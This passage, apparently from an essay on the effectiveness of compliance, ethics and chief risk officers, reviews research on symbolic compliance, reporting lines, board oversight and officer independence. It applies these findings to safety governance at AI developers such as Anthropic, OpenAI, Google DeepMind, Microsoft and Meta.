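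In the survey, outside pressure was associated with measures that are easy to keep separate from a company's everyday work. Commitment from top managers was associated with both these measures and those that are harder to separate. This suggests that an officer whom the chief executive wanted has better prospects than one whom investors demanded. The survey can't prove that commitment came first, since a good programme may make executives more committed. Still, a practitioner at RAND's 2009 conference also said that many compliance programmes are "set up to fail" because companies build them to tick off legal requirements and don't give them committed leaders.

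*Organizational Susceptibility to Institutional Complexity* (Chandler, 2014) examines the critical events that drive companies to adopt the ethics officer position and to implement it. It makes sense to treat these as two steps. After a scandal, a company can create the post within a week and announce it in a press release. Giving the officer staff, access to contracts, and backing the first time they refuse something takes much longer and is harder to publicise. In *Roles of compliance officers*, Gottschalk and Hamerton (2022) say that many companies respond to scandals with new rules and organisational changes that amount to window dressing. They also use a corruption scandal in Libya involving Yara, a Norwegian fertiliser company, to illustrate the undue pressure that compliance staff can face while wrongdoing is going on.

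In *The Dangers of Decoupling* (2010), Tammy MacLean and Michael Behnam argue that an empty compliance programme can do harm. They studied a financial services company that kept its programme separate from everyday work, and where misconduct in sales had become routine. Employees could see the separation and stopped regarding the programme as legitimate, so it had little influence on them. Outsiders saw only that the programme existed, and were reassured. MacLean and Behnam call the result a legitimacy façade. It allowed misconduct to spread until it was normal practice, and the company eventually lost the outside trust that the programme had helped it keep.

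This convincingly describes how a decoupled programme could do harm, but it covers only one company, which the researchers studied because things had gone badly wrong there. The misconduct might have spread as fast with no programme. The argument is strongest about outsiders. If a regulator or customer would have looked more closely at a company with no compliance staff, then hiring some for show delayed that scrutiny.

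### Whether the law rewards appearances

Several parts of American law, including the sentencing guidelines, treat a company more leniently if it can show it had an "effective" compliance programme. Krawiec, in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance*, argues that this leniency is a mistake because courts and regulators struggle to tell a working programme from a good imitation, especially after the event, and the features they look for are easy to copy. A company that profits from breaking the law can therefore set up a programme, keep breaking the law, and face a smaller penalty when it is caught.

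The incentive is easy to see in numbers:

expected cost of breaking the law = chance that prosecutors find out × fine + cost of the programme

In an invented example, a scheme would earn a company $3 million. Prosecutors have a 25% chance of finding out, and the fine would be $20 million. Without a programme, the expected cost is $5 million, so the scheme isn't worth it. Now suppose the company spends $500,000 on a programme that changes nothing but leads the judge to cut the fine by 60%, the largest reduction that Krawiec attributes to a programme under the sentencing guidelines. The fine falls to $8 million and the expected cost, including the programme, falls to $2.5 million, which is less than the scheme would earn.

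Krawiec's other objection is that honest companies waste money. Even a company with committed managers and a good culture has to buy the standard features, because a court may treat it harshly for lacking them when an employee breaks the law. The people who sell those features benefit from the uncertainty. Some in the industry called the 1991 guidelines "The Ethics Consultants Full Employment Act". Krawiec also cites the argument that boards, on the advice of lawyers, overestimated the risk of personal liability after a 1996 Delaware ruling that directors must make sure their company has a reasonable system for reporting problems to them.

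The best examples come from employment law. In 1999 the Supreme Court decided that an employer can avoid punitive damages for discrimination by its managers if it made good-faith efforts to comply with the law. In 2003 an appeals court spared a hospital such damages because it had an anti-discrimination policy, a grievance policy and a diversity training programme. In an earlier case, a Maryland court was satisfied that an employer had "published, maintained, and distributed" its policies. In the passages Krawiec quotes, the courts relied on what the employers had set up and cited no evidence that discrimination had fallen. The hospital's training is a particularly weak reason, since diversity training achieved so little in Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly's study. But Krawiec acknowledges that in many cases courts found an employer's procedures inadequate.

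Jennifer Arlen and Reinier Kraakman had already defended the sentencing reduction in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (1997), and their defence is still a good reply to Krawiec. A company that investigates itself creates evidence against itself. If an honest audit at the invented company would raise the chance that prosecutors find out from 25% to 50%, and the fine is $20 million, the audit doubles the expected fine from $5 million to $10 million. The company is then better off without the audit. If the audit also earns a 60% reduction, the expected fine falls to $4 million, and the audit becomes the cheaper choice. This is a strong argument for rewarding companies that find and report their own offences, which prosecutors can verify, but a weaker one for rewarding companies for having a compliance office.

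Judges almost never grant the reduction, which Krawiec attributes to the kind of company that gets convicted rather than to judges seeing through weak programmes. Most convicted companies are small, often with no money for a programme and with senior managers who took part in the crime. Large companies usually negotiate a settlement or plea agreement in which their programmes count, so the argument is mostly about how well prosecutors can judge a programme. Since 2017 the Justice Department has published a list of questions for prosecutors to ask, including whether the programme works in practice. This addresses Krawiec's complaint in principle, but prosecutors still rely mainly on documents and witnesses that the company provides.

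Yockey (2012) accepts part of this criticism but proposes a different solution. Writing about the American law against foreign bribery, Yockey argues that enforcement policy encourages static compliance programmes that can't keep up with changing risks, and wants regulators and companies to work together and experiment with better ones. Krawiec is wary of collaboration because companies and their advisers have the most influence over how vague rules work in practice and will tend to fill the gaps in their own favour. She does not claim that collaboration always fails.

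Krawiec is more persuasive about the incentive than about how many programmes are cosmetic, since the evidence that programmes don't work is thin.

### When a real officer makes things worse

Even an officer with enough influence can use it badly, as may have happened at American banks before the financial crisis.

In the early 2000s, after a series of scandals, the US federal government introduced rules to restrain risk-taking. Many banks responded by promoting their risk experts to chief risk officer, partly to show that they took the rules seriously. *The Hazards of Expert Control* (Kim Pernell, Jiwook Jung and Frank Dobbin, 2017) examined the 157 largest American banks between 1995 and 2010 to explain why banks that did this then bought so many new and complex derivatives. Derivatives are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or the chance that a borrower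 defaults. According to a summary from the University of Toronto, banks with a chief risk officer were substantially more likely to use the riskiest types, credit derivatives and privately negotiated options and swaps. They were no more likely to use futures and forwards, which are older and safer.

Pernell, Jung and Dobbin offer two explanations. The better known is moral licensing, the tendency of people who have done something good to permit themselves something worse. Once a bank had an executive in charge of risk, managers in other departments could feel that somebody else was handling it and police themselves less. The other explanation is the officers' own aims. Risk managers had lost influence during the calm 1990s and won it back by promising to maximise risk-adjusted returns, meaning profit relative to the risk taken. Officers with this aim might well recommend the new derivatives.

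Moral licensing has the weaker support. The researchers had data on what banks held, not on whether managers became less careful. The officers' aims could explain the same rise in derivatives even if managers stayed as cautious as before. Canada is also some evidence against licensing, because many banks there appointed chief risk officers before the crisis yet had much less trouble with derivatives. If an appointment alone made managers careless, Canadian managers should have become careless too. Pernell wonders whether Canadian officers had different aims, or whether chief executives and large investors restrained them. Canadian banking rules may also have made a difference.

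Both explanations assume that the appointment came before the bank's interest in derivatives, which might be wrong. A bank may promote a chief risk officer because it already plans to trade more derivatives and needs somebody to manage them. *The Rise of Risky Derivatives*, an earlier 2016 version of the study, also considered the influence of chief executives and fund managers, who could have wanted higher returns regardless of who was in charge of risk.

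These causes are hard to separate at JP Morgan, which promoted a chief risk officer in 2002. The assets underlying its credit derivatives nearly tripled by the next year, and by 2008 were more than twenty times their 2002 level. But the worldwide market for credit default swaps, the most common credit derivative, also grew more than tenfold over those six years. The contrast with futures and forwards helps a little, since a bank that was simply growing would probably have bought more of those too, but it doesn't rule out a deliberate move into the new products. A large holding also isn't always a large risk, because banks use derivatives to protect themselves against losses as well.

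A later law, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, made a better test possible by requiring listed banks with at least $50 billion of assets to have a chief risk officer, and those with at least $10 billion to have a risk committee on the board. The banks had until 2015 to comply. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) followed 94 banks from 2005 to 2015. Nobody seems to have attempted this kind of natural experiment with the compliance officers of investment advisers.

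Balasubramanyan and colleagues measured risk by how much a bank's share price moved from day to day, and by the average loss on the worst 5% of days. They compared the change in risk at banks that the law forced to act with the change at banks that already met its requirements. They found no effect from the risk committee and weak evidence that the chief risk officer increased risk. They then compared banks on either side of the size thresholds and found no effect from the committee or the officer.

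The second comparison is looser than it sounds, because for the chief risk officer it included banks with assets anywhere from $20 billion to $80 billion. The whole sample also had so few banks that a moderate effect could have gone unnoticed. The result doesn't directly contradict Pernell, Jung and Dobbin, because it concerns share prices in a different period, when regulators were watching banks more closely.

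The result fits decoupling well. Balasubramanyan and colleagues suggest that some banks may have treated the requirements as a nuisance, or appointed people who weren't qualified to catch serious problems. The researchers counted any executive with "risk" in their title as a chief risk officer and couldn't tell whether that person reported directly to the chief executive and the risk committee, as the law required, so their finding is about having the title. They found strong evidence that risk fell after the law passed. Other parts of the law may explain the fall, though bank shares would probably have become less volatile after the crisis anyway.

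These studies give a board little reason to think that appointing a chief risk officer by itself reduces risk, and some reason to worry about what the officer is trying to achieve. Moral licensing remains a reasonable guess, which an AI developer could test by checking its own records to see whether engineers report fewer safety problems once the company has a safety lead to find them.

### When outside enforcement gives the role substance

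Decoupling depends on outsiders not seeing what a company does, and inspectors can see some of it. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied whether American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act kept their promises to regulate themselves between 1993 and 2003. Facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators closely watched them and their competitors. They were also more likely to do so if they had promised without an explicit threat of sanctions.

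Surveillance helps where threats don't because a plant manager who expects an inspector every year has a reason to keep a commitment, while one who signs it to escape a penalty has got what they wanted on the day they sign. Short and Toffel attribute the difference to managers' own motivation to comply, which regulators can strengthen or undermine by how they enforce the law. This agrees with Weaver, Treviño and Cochran's finding that outside pressure mostly produced the ethics measures that were easiest to separate from daily work.

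A companion study by Toffel and Short looked at an Environmental Protection Agency self-policing programme. Government Executive's *Assessing the New Regulatory Regime* (2008) reported that facilities that committed to policing themselves had fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution, and that regulators then scrutinised them less. The evidence for both effects was strong among facilities with clean records and absent among those with a history of violations. Facilities chose whether to join, so some of the improvement could have come from managers who already meant to clean up.

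Regulators who reward a company's promise by inspecting less often remove one of the things that make companies keep promises. That seems to do little harm at a plant with a good record, but the promise is worth much less at a plant with a bad one. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can't replace ordinary deterrence.

These two studies are about facilities' commitments and don't isolate the person responsible for them. Patricia Kanashiro and Jorge Rivera come closer in *Do Chief Sustainability Officers Make Companies Greener?* (2019), which tests whether regulatory pressure changes the relationship between having such an officer and a company's environmental performance. They found that the relationship was more favourable where regulation was stricter. An officer can much more easily get a new chimney filter approved if the alternative is a fine. Companies under strict regulation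 may also choose better-qualified officers, because a weak one would cost them more. Either way, an average across all companies, like the one Fu, Tang and Chen reported for sustainability officers, may hide large differences between industries.

Enforcement also affects people inside a company differently. Garry Gray and Susan Silbey (2014), in *Governing Inside the Organization*, observed safety practices at several sites and found that people saw the regulator as an ally, a threat or an obstacle, depending on their expertise, their authority and how continuous their relationship with the regulator was. A safety officer who speaks to the same inspector every few months might welcome the next visit as support for a request that managers have been ignoring, while a production manager might see it as an interruption to work. AI developers now face some legal duties too, but few safety leads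 have had time to build such a relationship with an inspector.

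## Reporting lines and access to the board

An officer with no inspector to call on depends mostly on the people above them in the company. The officer's reporting line is the person or body they answer to. Whoever that is sets the officer's tasks, reviews their work and usually has a large say in their budget. They also hear bad news from the officer first and can decide how much to pass on.

Suppose a compliance officer at a company that makes hip implants learns that salespeople have been paying surgeons to use them. If the officer reports to the head of sales, they have to tell someone whose bonus depends on selling those implants. The head of sales may stop the payments, but could also ask for more evidence, tell the chief executive that a few people need retraining, or give the officer an urgent project elsewhere. The board might then hear nothing about the payments for a year. An officer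 who reports to the board's audit committee could raise them at its next meeting.

In many companies, the officer has a "solid line" to an executive, who directs their work, and a "dotted line" to the board or a central department, which receives reports and can ask questions. The dotted line helps only if the officer is willing to use it against the executive's wishes.

### Reporting to the head of a business

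Some companies place risk and compliance staff inside the business unit they monitor, working under the unit's head. These staff can spot problems early because they attend the unit's meetings. But their boss has the most to lose if they report what they see.

Wells Fargo had this arrangement when it pushed branch staff to sell each customer as many products as possible and rewarded them for doing so. *Board Compliance* (Armour, Garrett and colleagues, 2020) recounts that the incentives led to widespread fraud, and customers discovered products in their names that they had never agreed to. The bank paid about $575 million in fines and settlements and fired more than 5,000 employees.

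In their *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017), Wells Fargo's independent directors traced part of the bank's sales practices failure to the reporting line. The risk officer for the Community Bank, the retail division, reported to the division's head, Carrie Tolstedt. The bank's chief risk officer had little authority over the division, and central departments habitually deferred to the people who ran each business. In May 2015, management told the board's risk committee that the division had dismissed 230 employees over sales practices. The directors did not learn that the total was about 5,300 until the bank settled with regulators in September 2016.

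A stronger reporting line to the central risk office wouldn't have changed the sales targets, but it might have got the true number to the board a year earlier. Even that is uncertain, because the bank's lawyers and internal auditors, who worked outside the division, also failed to see how serious the problem was. The directors were investigating a failure that happened under their own supervision, so they had a reason to stress what managers hadn't told them. The Federal Reserve, dissatisfied with the board's response, restricted the bank's growth in early 2018 as four directors departed, and criticised the former lead director in a letter.

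### Reporting to the general counsel

An officer who reports to the general counsel has a powerful ally, because a general counsel can usually see the chief executive at short notice. Many compliance questions are also legal questions, and separate legal and compliance departments may end up investigating the same complaint. Ben Heineman, a former general counsel of General Electric, has argued against splitting the two. Michele DeStefano, in *Creating a Culture of Compliance* (2014), also questioned whether a separate department is the way to get employees to follow the rules. An officer outside the legal department can also lose legal privilege, and some of the officers interviewed for *The Practice* had found that colleagues were more guarded without it.

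The main argument for separating compliance from the legal department is that a general counsel has to defend the company. A compliance officer who finds evidence of bribery wants managers to know so that they can stop the bribery, but a lawyer who expects a lawsuit may want few people to see the evidence and little of it in writing. In 2003 Senator Charles Grassley criticised the hospital company Tenet Healthcare for having the same person as general counsel and chief compliance officer. When Pfizer settled charges of illegal drug marketing in 2009, its agreement with the health department's inspector general barred its compliance chief from reporting to the general counsel or the chief financial officer.

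Wells Fargo's lawyers, for example, focused on what the sales cases might cost in damages and fines, according to the directors' report. Because they expected the sum to be modest, they didn't recognise that something much larger had gone wrong.

Nobody seems to have shown that companies break the law less often when their compliance department is separate from the legal department. A company could probably get much of the benefit by keeping the officer in the legal department and letting them meet independent directors without the general counsel present. This compromise suits an officer who looks for bribes better than it suits a safety lead, because much of what a safety lead objects to is legal and a legal department has less reason to pursue it.

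### Reporting to the chief executive or the board

An ethics officer who reports to the chief executive can get a decision quickly, because the chief executive can overrule the head of any business unit. But sometimes the chief executive is the one who wants to take the risk. Directors can overrule a chief executive, though they meet only occasionally and learn most of what they know about the company from its managers.

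The best-known comparison of the two arrangements comes from American banks in the financial crisis. In *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) collected data on how banks governed risk in 2006, the last full year before the crisis. They then measured each bank's share returns and return on equity (profit relative to shareholders' investment) from July 2007 to December 2008, with a main sample of 372 banks.

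Banks whose chief risk officer reported directly to the board did significantly better than the others, which in these 18 months mostly meant their shares lost less. Banks whose officer reported to the chief executive did significantly worse. Aebi and colleagues think this is because the two executives can have conflicting interests. A powerful chief executive may increase a bank's growth and profit when markets are rising, but the bank may then suffer large losses in a crisis.

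This is the most direct evidence that a reporting line matters, but the result may have other explanations. A board that wanted to hear from its risk officer in 2006 may also have been more careful about mortgages, and would then have lost less money whoever the officer reported to. Only 49 of the 372 banks (13%) had a senior risk officer on the executive board, so comparisons between such officers involve far fewer banks than the full sample. The researchers also tested other risk arrangements, including that seat and a dedicated risk committee, and most had no significant relationship with performance. When researchers test several arrangements, one may stand out by chance.

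Aebi and colleagues point out that a strong risk officer may lower a bank's returns during a boom, when investors would prefer that it took the same risks as its competitors. A study of 2004 to 2006 might therefore have found higher returns at banks whose risk officers reported to the chief executive. Because the researchers measured returns to shareholders, their results don't show which banks did less harm to borrowers or taxpayers.

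Boards were also not always more cautious than chief executives. Aebi and colleagues cite a study by David Erkens and others of 296 financial firms in 30 countries, which found that firms with more independent boards had worse share returns during the crisis. In Aebi and colleagues' own data, independent boards didn't protect banks either. They suggest that before the crisis, boards had pushed banks to take risks to earn more for shareholders, and that these risks later turned out badly. An officer with direct access to such a board would have struggled to persuade it to be more cautious.

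Balasubramanyan and colleagues found no reduction in risk when the Dodd-Frank Act forced some banks to appoint a chief risk officer. They couldn't see whom the new officers reported to, so reporting lines may help explain the result. A chief risk officer may achieve little without access to the board. But direct reporting in 2006 may have been mainly a sign of a careful board, in which case requiring it at other banks would do little.

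### How closely boards watch compliance

A reporting line to the board is more useful if some directors have time to listen. Armour and colleagues found that fewer than 5% of American public companies had a separate board committee for compliance. All public companies must have an audit committee, and many boards add compliance to its work. But an audit committee mainly deals with the company's accounts and auditors, and its members may know little about bribery or product safety. Armour and colleagues also compared the charters of the two kinds of committee and found that compliance committees had a much more focused duty to oversee compliance policies and staff.

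Prosecutors seldom require a compliance committee on the board. Armour and colleagues examined 374 plea bargains and deferred prosecution agreements (deals in which a company avoids a trial by meeting certain conditions) that public companies had made since 2001, and only five required one. Prosecutors more often ask for improvements to the compliance programme itself, but they do not always ask the company to assess whether it works. In Brandon Garrett's earlier count of 255 deferred prosecution agreements from 2001 to 2012, 55 required such an assessment.

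Companies that had been prosecuted were nevertheless much more likely to create a committee, probably because their directors had more compliance work to oversee. Being in a heavily regulated industry was only weakly linked to having one, so boards seem to act mostly after a prosecution. Boards were also more likely to set up a committee if one of their directors already sat on another board that had one, which suggests that directors tend to have good experiences with these committees.

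Boards can have ordinary reasons for not having a compliance committee. Directors' time is limited, and companies with compliance committees tended to be larger and perhaps to have bigger boards. Because so few companies have one, investors may also take a new committee as a sign of trouble.

Armour and colleagues measured whether companies had committees, not whether the committees reduced misconduct, and they say their data don't support causal conclusions. Simply comparing misconduct at companies with and without committees would run into the selection effect again, because prosecuted companies are the most likely to have a committee.

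### The law on reaching the board

The 2004 revision of the American sentencing guidelines called for the officer to have direct access to the board, but a large company still lost all credit for its programme if a senior executive took part in the crime. An amendment in November 2010 let such a company keep the credit if it met four conditions:

- The people who run the programme have a direct reporting obligation to the board or one of its committees.
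- The programme found the offence before anyone outside the company did, or was likely to.
- The company promptly reported the offence to the government.
- Nobody who runs the programme took part in the offence, condoned it or deliberately ignored it.

A direct reporting obligation means the officer has express authority to speak to the board personally and promptly about any suspected crime. The officer must also report to the board at least once a year on how well the programme is working. They can still answer to the general counsel from day to day, so the amendment doesn't settle the argument about separate departments.

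The credit can cut a company's fine by more than half. For example, a senior executive's involvement adds 5 points to the culpability score of a company with more than 5,000 employees. The company can offset those points by reporting itself, cooperating and accepting responsibility. If its base fine is $10 million, it then faces a fine of $10–20 million, which credit for its compliance programme reduces to $4–8 million. Before the amendment, the executive's involvement would have ruled that credit out. Few companies are ever sentenced under the guidelines, but prosecutors consider a similar question when they decide whether to bring charges. Armour and colleagues note that Justice Department guidance suggests a direct channel from compliance officers to independent directors, to avoid the conflicts that can arise when reports go through the chief executive.

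Shareholders can also sue directors who failed to watch for lawbreaking. The courts of Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, have largely set the standard. In *Caremark* (1996), the court said directors should make sure the company has a system that gives them timely and accurate information, including about whether the company is obeying the law. If the system turns up a warning sign, they have to respond.

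Directors can easily satisfy this duty. In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the Delaware Supreme Court held that directors are liable only if they utterly failed to set up a reporting system, or set one up and then consciously ignored it. Directors who receive regular reports and make a poor decision in good faith are usually safe.

In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the directors may have done too little even by this standard. Blue Bell, an ice cream company, sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. Managers had received warnings about contamination, but the board had no food safety committee, no regular time to discuss food safety and no procedure for managers to report such warnings to the board. The Delaware Supreme Court allowed a shareholder's lawsuit to go ahead, partly because food safety was central to a company that made only ice cream.

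In 2023, in a case about sexual harassment at McDonald's, a Delaware judge ruled that corporate officers, like directors, have a duty of oversight. The company's head of human resources had to watch for warning signs in that area and report them upward. Presumably a chief compliance officer has the same duty, as does a safety lead who is a corporate officer. The court later dismissed the claims against McDonald's directors, who had taken some action on the problem.

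For a company that sells little besides AI models, model safety is probably as central as food safety was for Blue Bell, so its directors would be wise to have a regular procedure for hearing about it. But cases like Blue Bell's mostly concern broken laws, and Delaware courts are much more reluctant to hold directors liable for taking a lawful business risk. California's SB 53 makes claims over model safety a little easier to bring, because a developer that ignores its own safety framework may now also be breaking the law. A dangerous release that followed the framework would be much harder to challenge.

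### Anthropic's board and Long-Term Benefit Trust

A company may have to tell its board about a model release, consult the board first, or get its approval. If the company only has to tell the board, the directors may find out after the release. If it has to consult them, they can object beforehand, but the chief executive can still go ahead. If it needs their approval, they can block the release.

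Two bodies above Anthropic's management, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), have some say over its models. The LTBT elects a majority of the board, and its trustees may not directly hold company stock. For the most part, the company only has to tell the board and the LTBT what it has decided.

Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report, which assesses the dangers of its models and explains why the company thinks the benefits justify them. Under the July 2026 version of its policy, specialists draft the report and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether any plans that depend on it can go ahead. After approving the report, they send it to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) with their decision and the internal feedback.

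The board and the LTBT must both approve the report if Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on comparison with its rivals. The company might argue, for instance, that releasing a risky model adds little danger because competitors already offer similar ones. A veto is useful here because a company under commercial pressure will often find that argument convincing. But someone must first decide whether the comparison plays a "major role" in the case, and the policy leaves judgement calls about its interpretation to the RSO. One of the two people whose decision the approval is meant to check may therefore also decide whether approval is needed. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, asks who ensures that the company gets the approvals it needs, and how management, the board and the trust would resolve a disagreement.

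The two bodies' roles vary from one decision to another:

| Decision at Anthropic | Board | LTBT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Risk Report | Told afterwards | Told afterwards |
| Risk Report that relies heavily on comparison with rivals | Must approve | Must approve |
| Change to the Responsible Scaling Policy | Must approve | Consulted |
| Choice of external reviewers | Consulted | Must approve |

Telling the board afterwards can still influence decisions. Directors can replace a chief executive, and the LTBT can replace most of the directors, so management has a reason to avoid choices that would shock them. But the rule about sending decisions to the board covers only Risk Reports, which don't accompany every new model. The policy also doesn't give the RSO a right to meet the board or the trust without the chief executive. If the RSO and the chief executive disagreed about a model, the directors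 might hear only the position the two eventually agreed on. The American sentencing guidelines reward companies for giving compliance officers this kind of private access.

In April 2026, the LTBT gained some ways to check what it hears, when Anthropic committed to brief it regularly and let it request an external review of a Risk Report. The reviewers must have no financial interest in the company. They receive the report within a week of the board and the LTBT receiving it, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. By then the chief executive and the RSO may already have acted on the report. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and the LTBT consider the report. Unless the LTBT asks for one, a review is compulsory only if the report covers a model that could greatly speed up AI research and the public version leaves out important information.

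The board also has a safety and risk committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters article from October 2026, listed its members as Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), reported that month that both held seats that the LTBT fills. The committee helps oversee the safety and security of models, but Anthropic's published policy doesn't give it a separate vote on releases. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker (2026) in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that he didn't think he had seen an explicit requirement to refer such decisions to the board.

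Before Anthropic's share offering in November 2026, one of the LTBT's four seats on the seven-member board was vacant. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, and loops notes that the chief executive could break a tie. The trust could have filled the seat, but until it did, its appointees were not a majority of the sitting directors.

Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a translated Wall Street Journal article, described the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) as able to block important decisions under rules that Anthropic hadn't disclosed. Days later, Anthropic filed the trust agreement with its prospectus. Sharma notes that outside shareholders can enforce the agreement only if they hold at least 10% of certain voting shares for a year and throughout the lawsuit. Very few investors could meet that requirement at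 a company worth more than a trillion dollars. The voting trustees, the company and the founders' holding company can also enforce the agreement.

The trust has considerable power over the board, but the founders are powerful too. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the founders' holding company has 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters, including the election of the directors the trust doesn't choose. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust.

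Mowshowitz also thinks the LTBT looks more like a body for good governance than one for AI safety, and its membership gives some support to this. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* that the four trustees in October 2026 were the head of a global health organisation, the head of a national security think tank, a former chair of the Federal Reserve and Stubbs. They have a lot of experience of running institutions and weighing evidence, but they would probably need help from the external reviewers or Anthropic's own staff to challenge a technical claim about a model.

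### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has more direct power over releases. The company created it in May 2024 with the chief executive, Sam Altman, as a member. Altman left the committee that September, when OpenAI made it an independent oversight body led by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University.

The committee now belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI's business and can appoint and remove all of the business's directors. In October 2025, OpenAI signed an agreement with California's attorney general as part of its restructuring. According to Stokel-Walker, the agreement explicitly authorizes the committee to require changes to safety procedures and to halt a release that meets the company's own safety thresholds. The committee can therefore act even if the company has set those thresholds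 too loosely.

At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group normally assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards. The chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates then decides whether the model is safe enough to release. The committee can halt a release but doesn't have to approve it, so if it hears about a problem late or can't decide what to do, the chief executive's decision stands. At Anthropic, in the one situation where board approval is compulsory, a hesitant board would delay the decision.

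The committee therefore depends heavily on good information. OpenAI merged its safety work back into research in 2026, so warnings from safety staff may first pass through managers who also want the models finished. The committee would be better informed if the head of safety could brief it without other managers present. OpenAI hasn't said whether the committee had a part in slowing work on its next model in August 2026.

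Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the board of the business. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". OpenAI has taken some steps to address this overlap. Kolter serves only on the foundation's board, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who became a foundation director in September 2026, attends the business's board as an observer without a vote. Aprill also points out that companies don't have to publish much about how they are governed, which makes it hard for outsiders to know how well these arrangements work.

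OpenAI's history shows that a board can have a legal power and be unable to use it. In November 2023 the directors fired Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Employees revolted, investors applied pressure, and Altman returned four days later. Most of the directors who had removed him left. An independent review found that the cause was a breakdown in trust, not a concern about safety, so this wasn't a test of a safety veto. Still, a committee that halted an important release could face the same pressure from employees and investors.

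### Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta

Larger technology companies have mostly left decisions about model risk to executives. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, in its February 2025 version, had internal councils approve the company's response when a model reached a warning threshold. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) gave the release decision to executive officers or their delegates, while a committee of Microsoft's board oversaw its responsible AI policies more generally. Meta's framework relied on a leadership team. None of the three required the board to approve a release.

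Meta, Alphabet and Microsoft have many other products, so their directors have less time for AI safety than directors at Anthropic or OpenAI. The usefulness of a reporting line to the board also depends on who elects the directors. Mark Zuckerberg is Meta's chief executive and holds a majority of its votes, so a safety lead who appealed to the board against him would be appealing to people he can replace. Google's founders have similar control over its parent company, Alphabet, though neither is its chief executive. Microsoft has no controlling shareholder, so an appeal to its board is more promising.

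## Appointment, dismissal, pay and conflicts of interest

An officer who has the right to speak to the board may still keep quiet if the chief executive controls their job and pay. Suppose the compliance officer at a drug company objects to a consulting contract for a doctor who prescribes many of the company's products. The head of sales complains, and the chief executive signs the contract anyway. In December the officer gets a smaller bonus than expected and a review that praises their knowledge but suggests they be more commercial. When a similar contract comes up in spring, they ask only for a few changes to the wording. A year later the sales team knows what the officer will accept, and the board still hasn't heard about the contracts with doctors.

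This kind of pressure is hard to prove. Nobody threatened this officer or told them to ignore a crime, and the bonus and the review may even have been fair, since compliance officers do sometimes object to harmless contracts. The pressure is also hard to study, because companies don't record the objections their officers decide not to make.

Low rank can discourage an ethics officer from speaking up, even if their pay is secure. An officer three levels below the head of sales has to ask for information as a favour, may get it too late to matter, and needs to be very sure of the facts before contradicting a senior executive in a meeting.

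Even a senior officer with a secure job may have personal reasons not to object. An officer who also runs a sales region, or who owns a lot of the company's shares, loses out when a profitable contract falls through. Protection from dismissal does little about this conflict of interest, because the officer's reluctance to object doesn't come from fear of being fired.

### Letting the board hire and fire

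Some American compliance officers already have protection from management. Hoffman, Neill and Stovall (2008) explain in *Mutual Fund Compliance Officer Independence and Corporate Governance* that the 2003 SEC rule requiring investment funds to appoint a compliance officer also gave the fund's board the power to hire and fire that person and approve their pay. After surveying compliance officers and fund directors, they concluded that the rule helps boards govern more effectively.

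Hoffman and colleagues also wanted the SEC to go further and bar employees of a mutual fund's investment adviser from serving as the fund's compliance officer. A mutual fund usually has few or no employees and pays an adviser to manage its money, and its compliance officer often works for that adviser. An officer who finds that the adviser has overcharged the fund has to report their own employer, whatever the fund's board thinks of the officer.

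The same three researchers argued that ethics officers in other industries need similar protection. They interviewed ten current and retired ethics officers by phone and asked who had hired them, who set their pay, who could fire them and whether reporting to management interfered with their work. They concluded that the board should hire ethics officers, decide whether to fire them and receive their reports directly.

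Ten interviews can show how management puts pressure on ethics officers, and retired officers can describe it without fear of losing their jobs, but ten is too few to show how common the pressure is. If six of ten randomly chosen officers reported pressure, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about a quarter to almost nine in ten. Some of the questions were also leading, such as whether the officer could work more effectively, or with less pressure, under the board. Hoffman had been the first executive director of the ethics officers' professional association, which had an interest in raising their status. Most importantly, the interviews recorded officers' opinions about independence and didn't compare misconduct at companies where the board hires the officer with misconduct at other companies.

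The proposal would change many companies. In a survey by the Society of Corporate Compliance and Ethics (SCCE), 45% of respondents said the officer at their organisation reported administratively to the chief executive, and only 11% said the board or one of its committees. Administrative reporting usually covers matters such as appraisals and leave, so it is a fair guide to whose approval the officer needs.

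Giving the board this power has drawbacks. A chief executive who wants a more agreeable officer can tell the board that the current one is difficult to work with, and the directors may have no way to check. Colleagues may also confide less in an officer they see as the board's informant.

### Rank and pay in banks

Researchers can't easily observe whether an officer feels free to object, but they can observe rank and sometimes pay. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, used both to study 72 large listed American banks between 1995 and 2010. They collected six facts about each bank in each year:

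- whether it had a chief risk officer, or an equivalent, for the whole bank
- whether that person was an executive officer
- whether that person was among the bank's five highest-paid executives
- the risk officer's pay, leaving out shares and options, as a fraction of the chief executive's total pay
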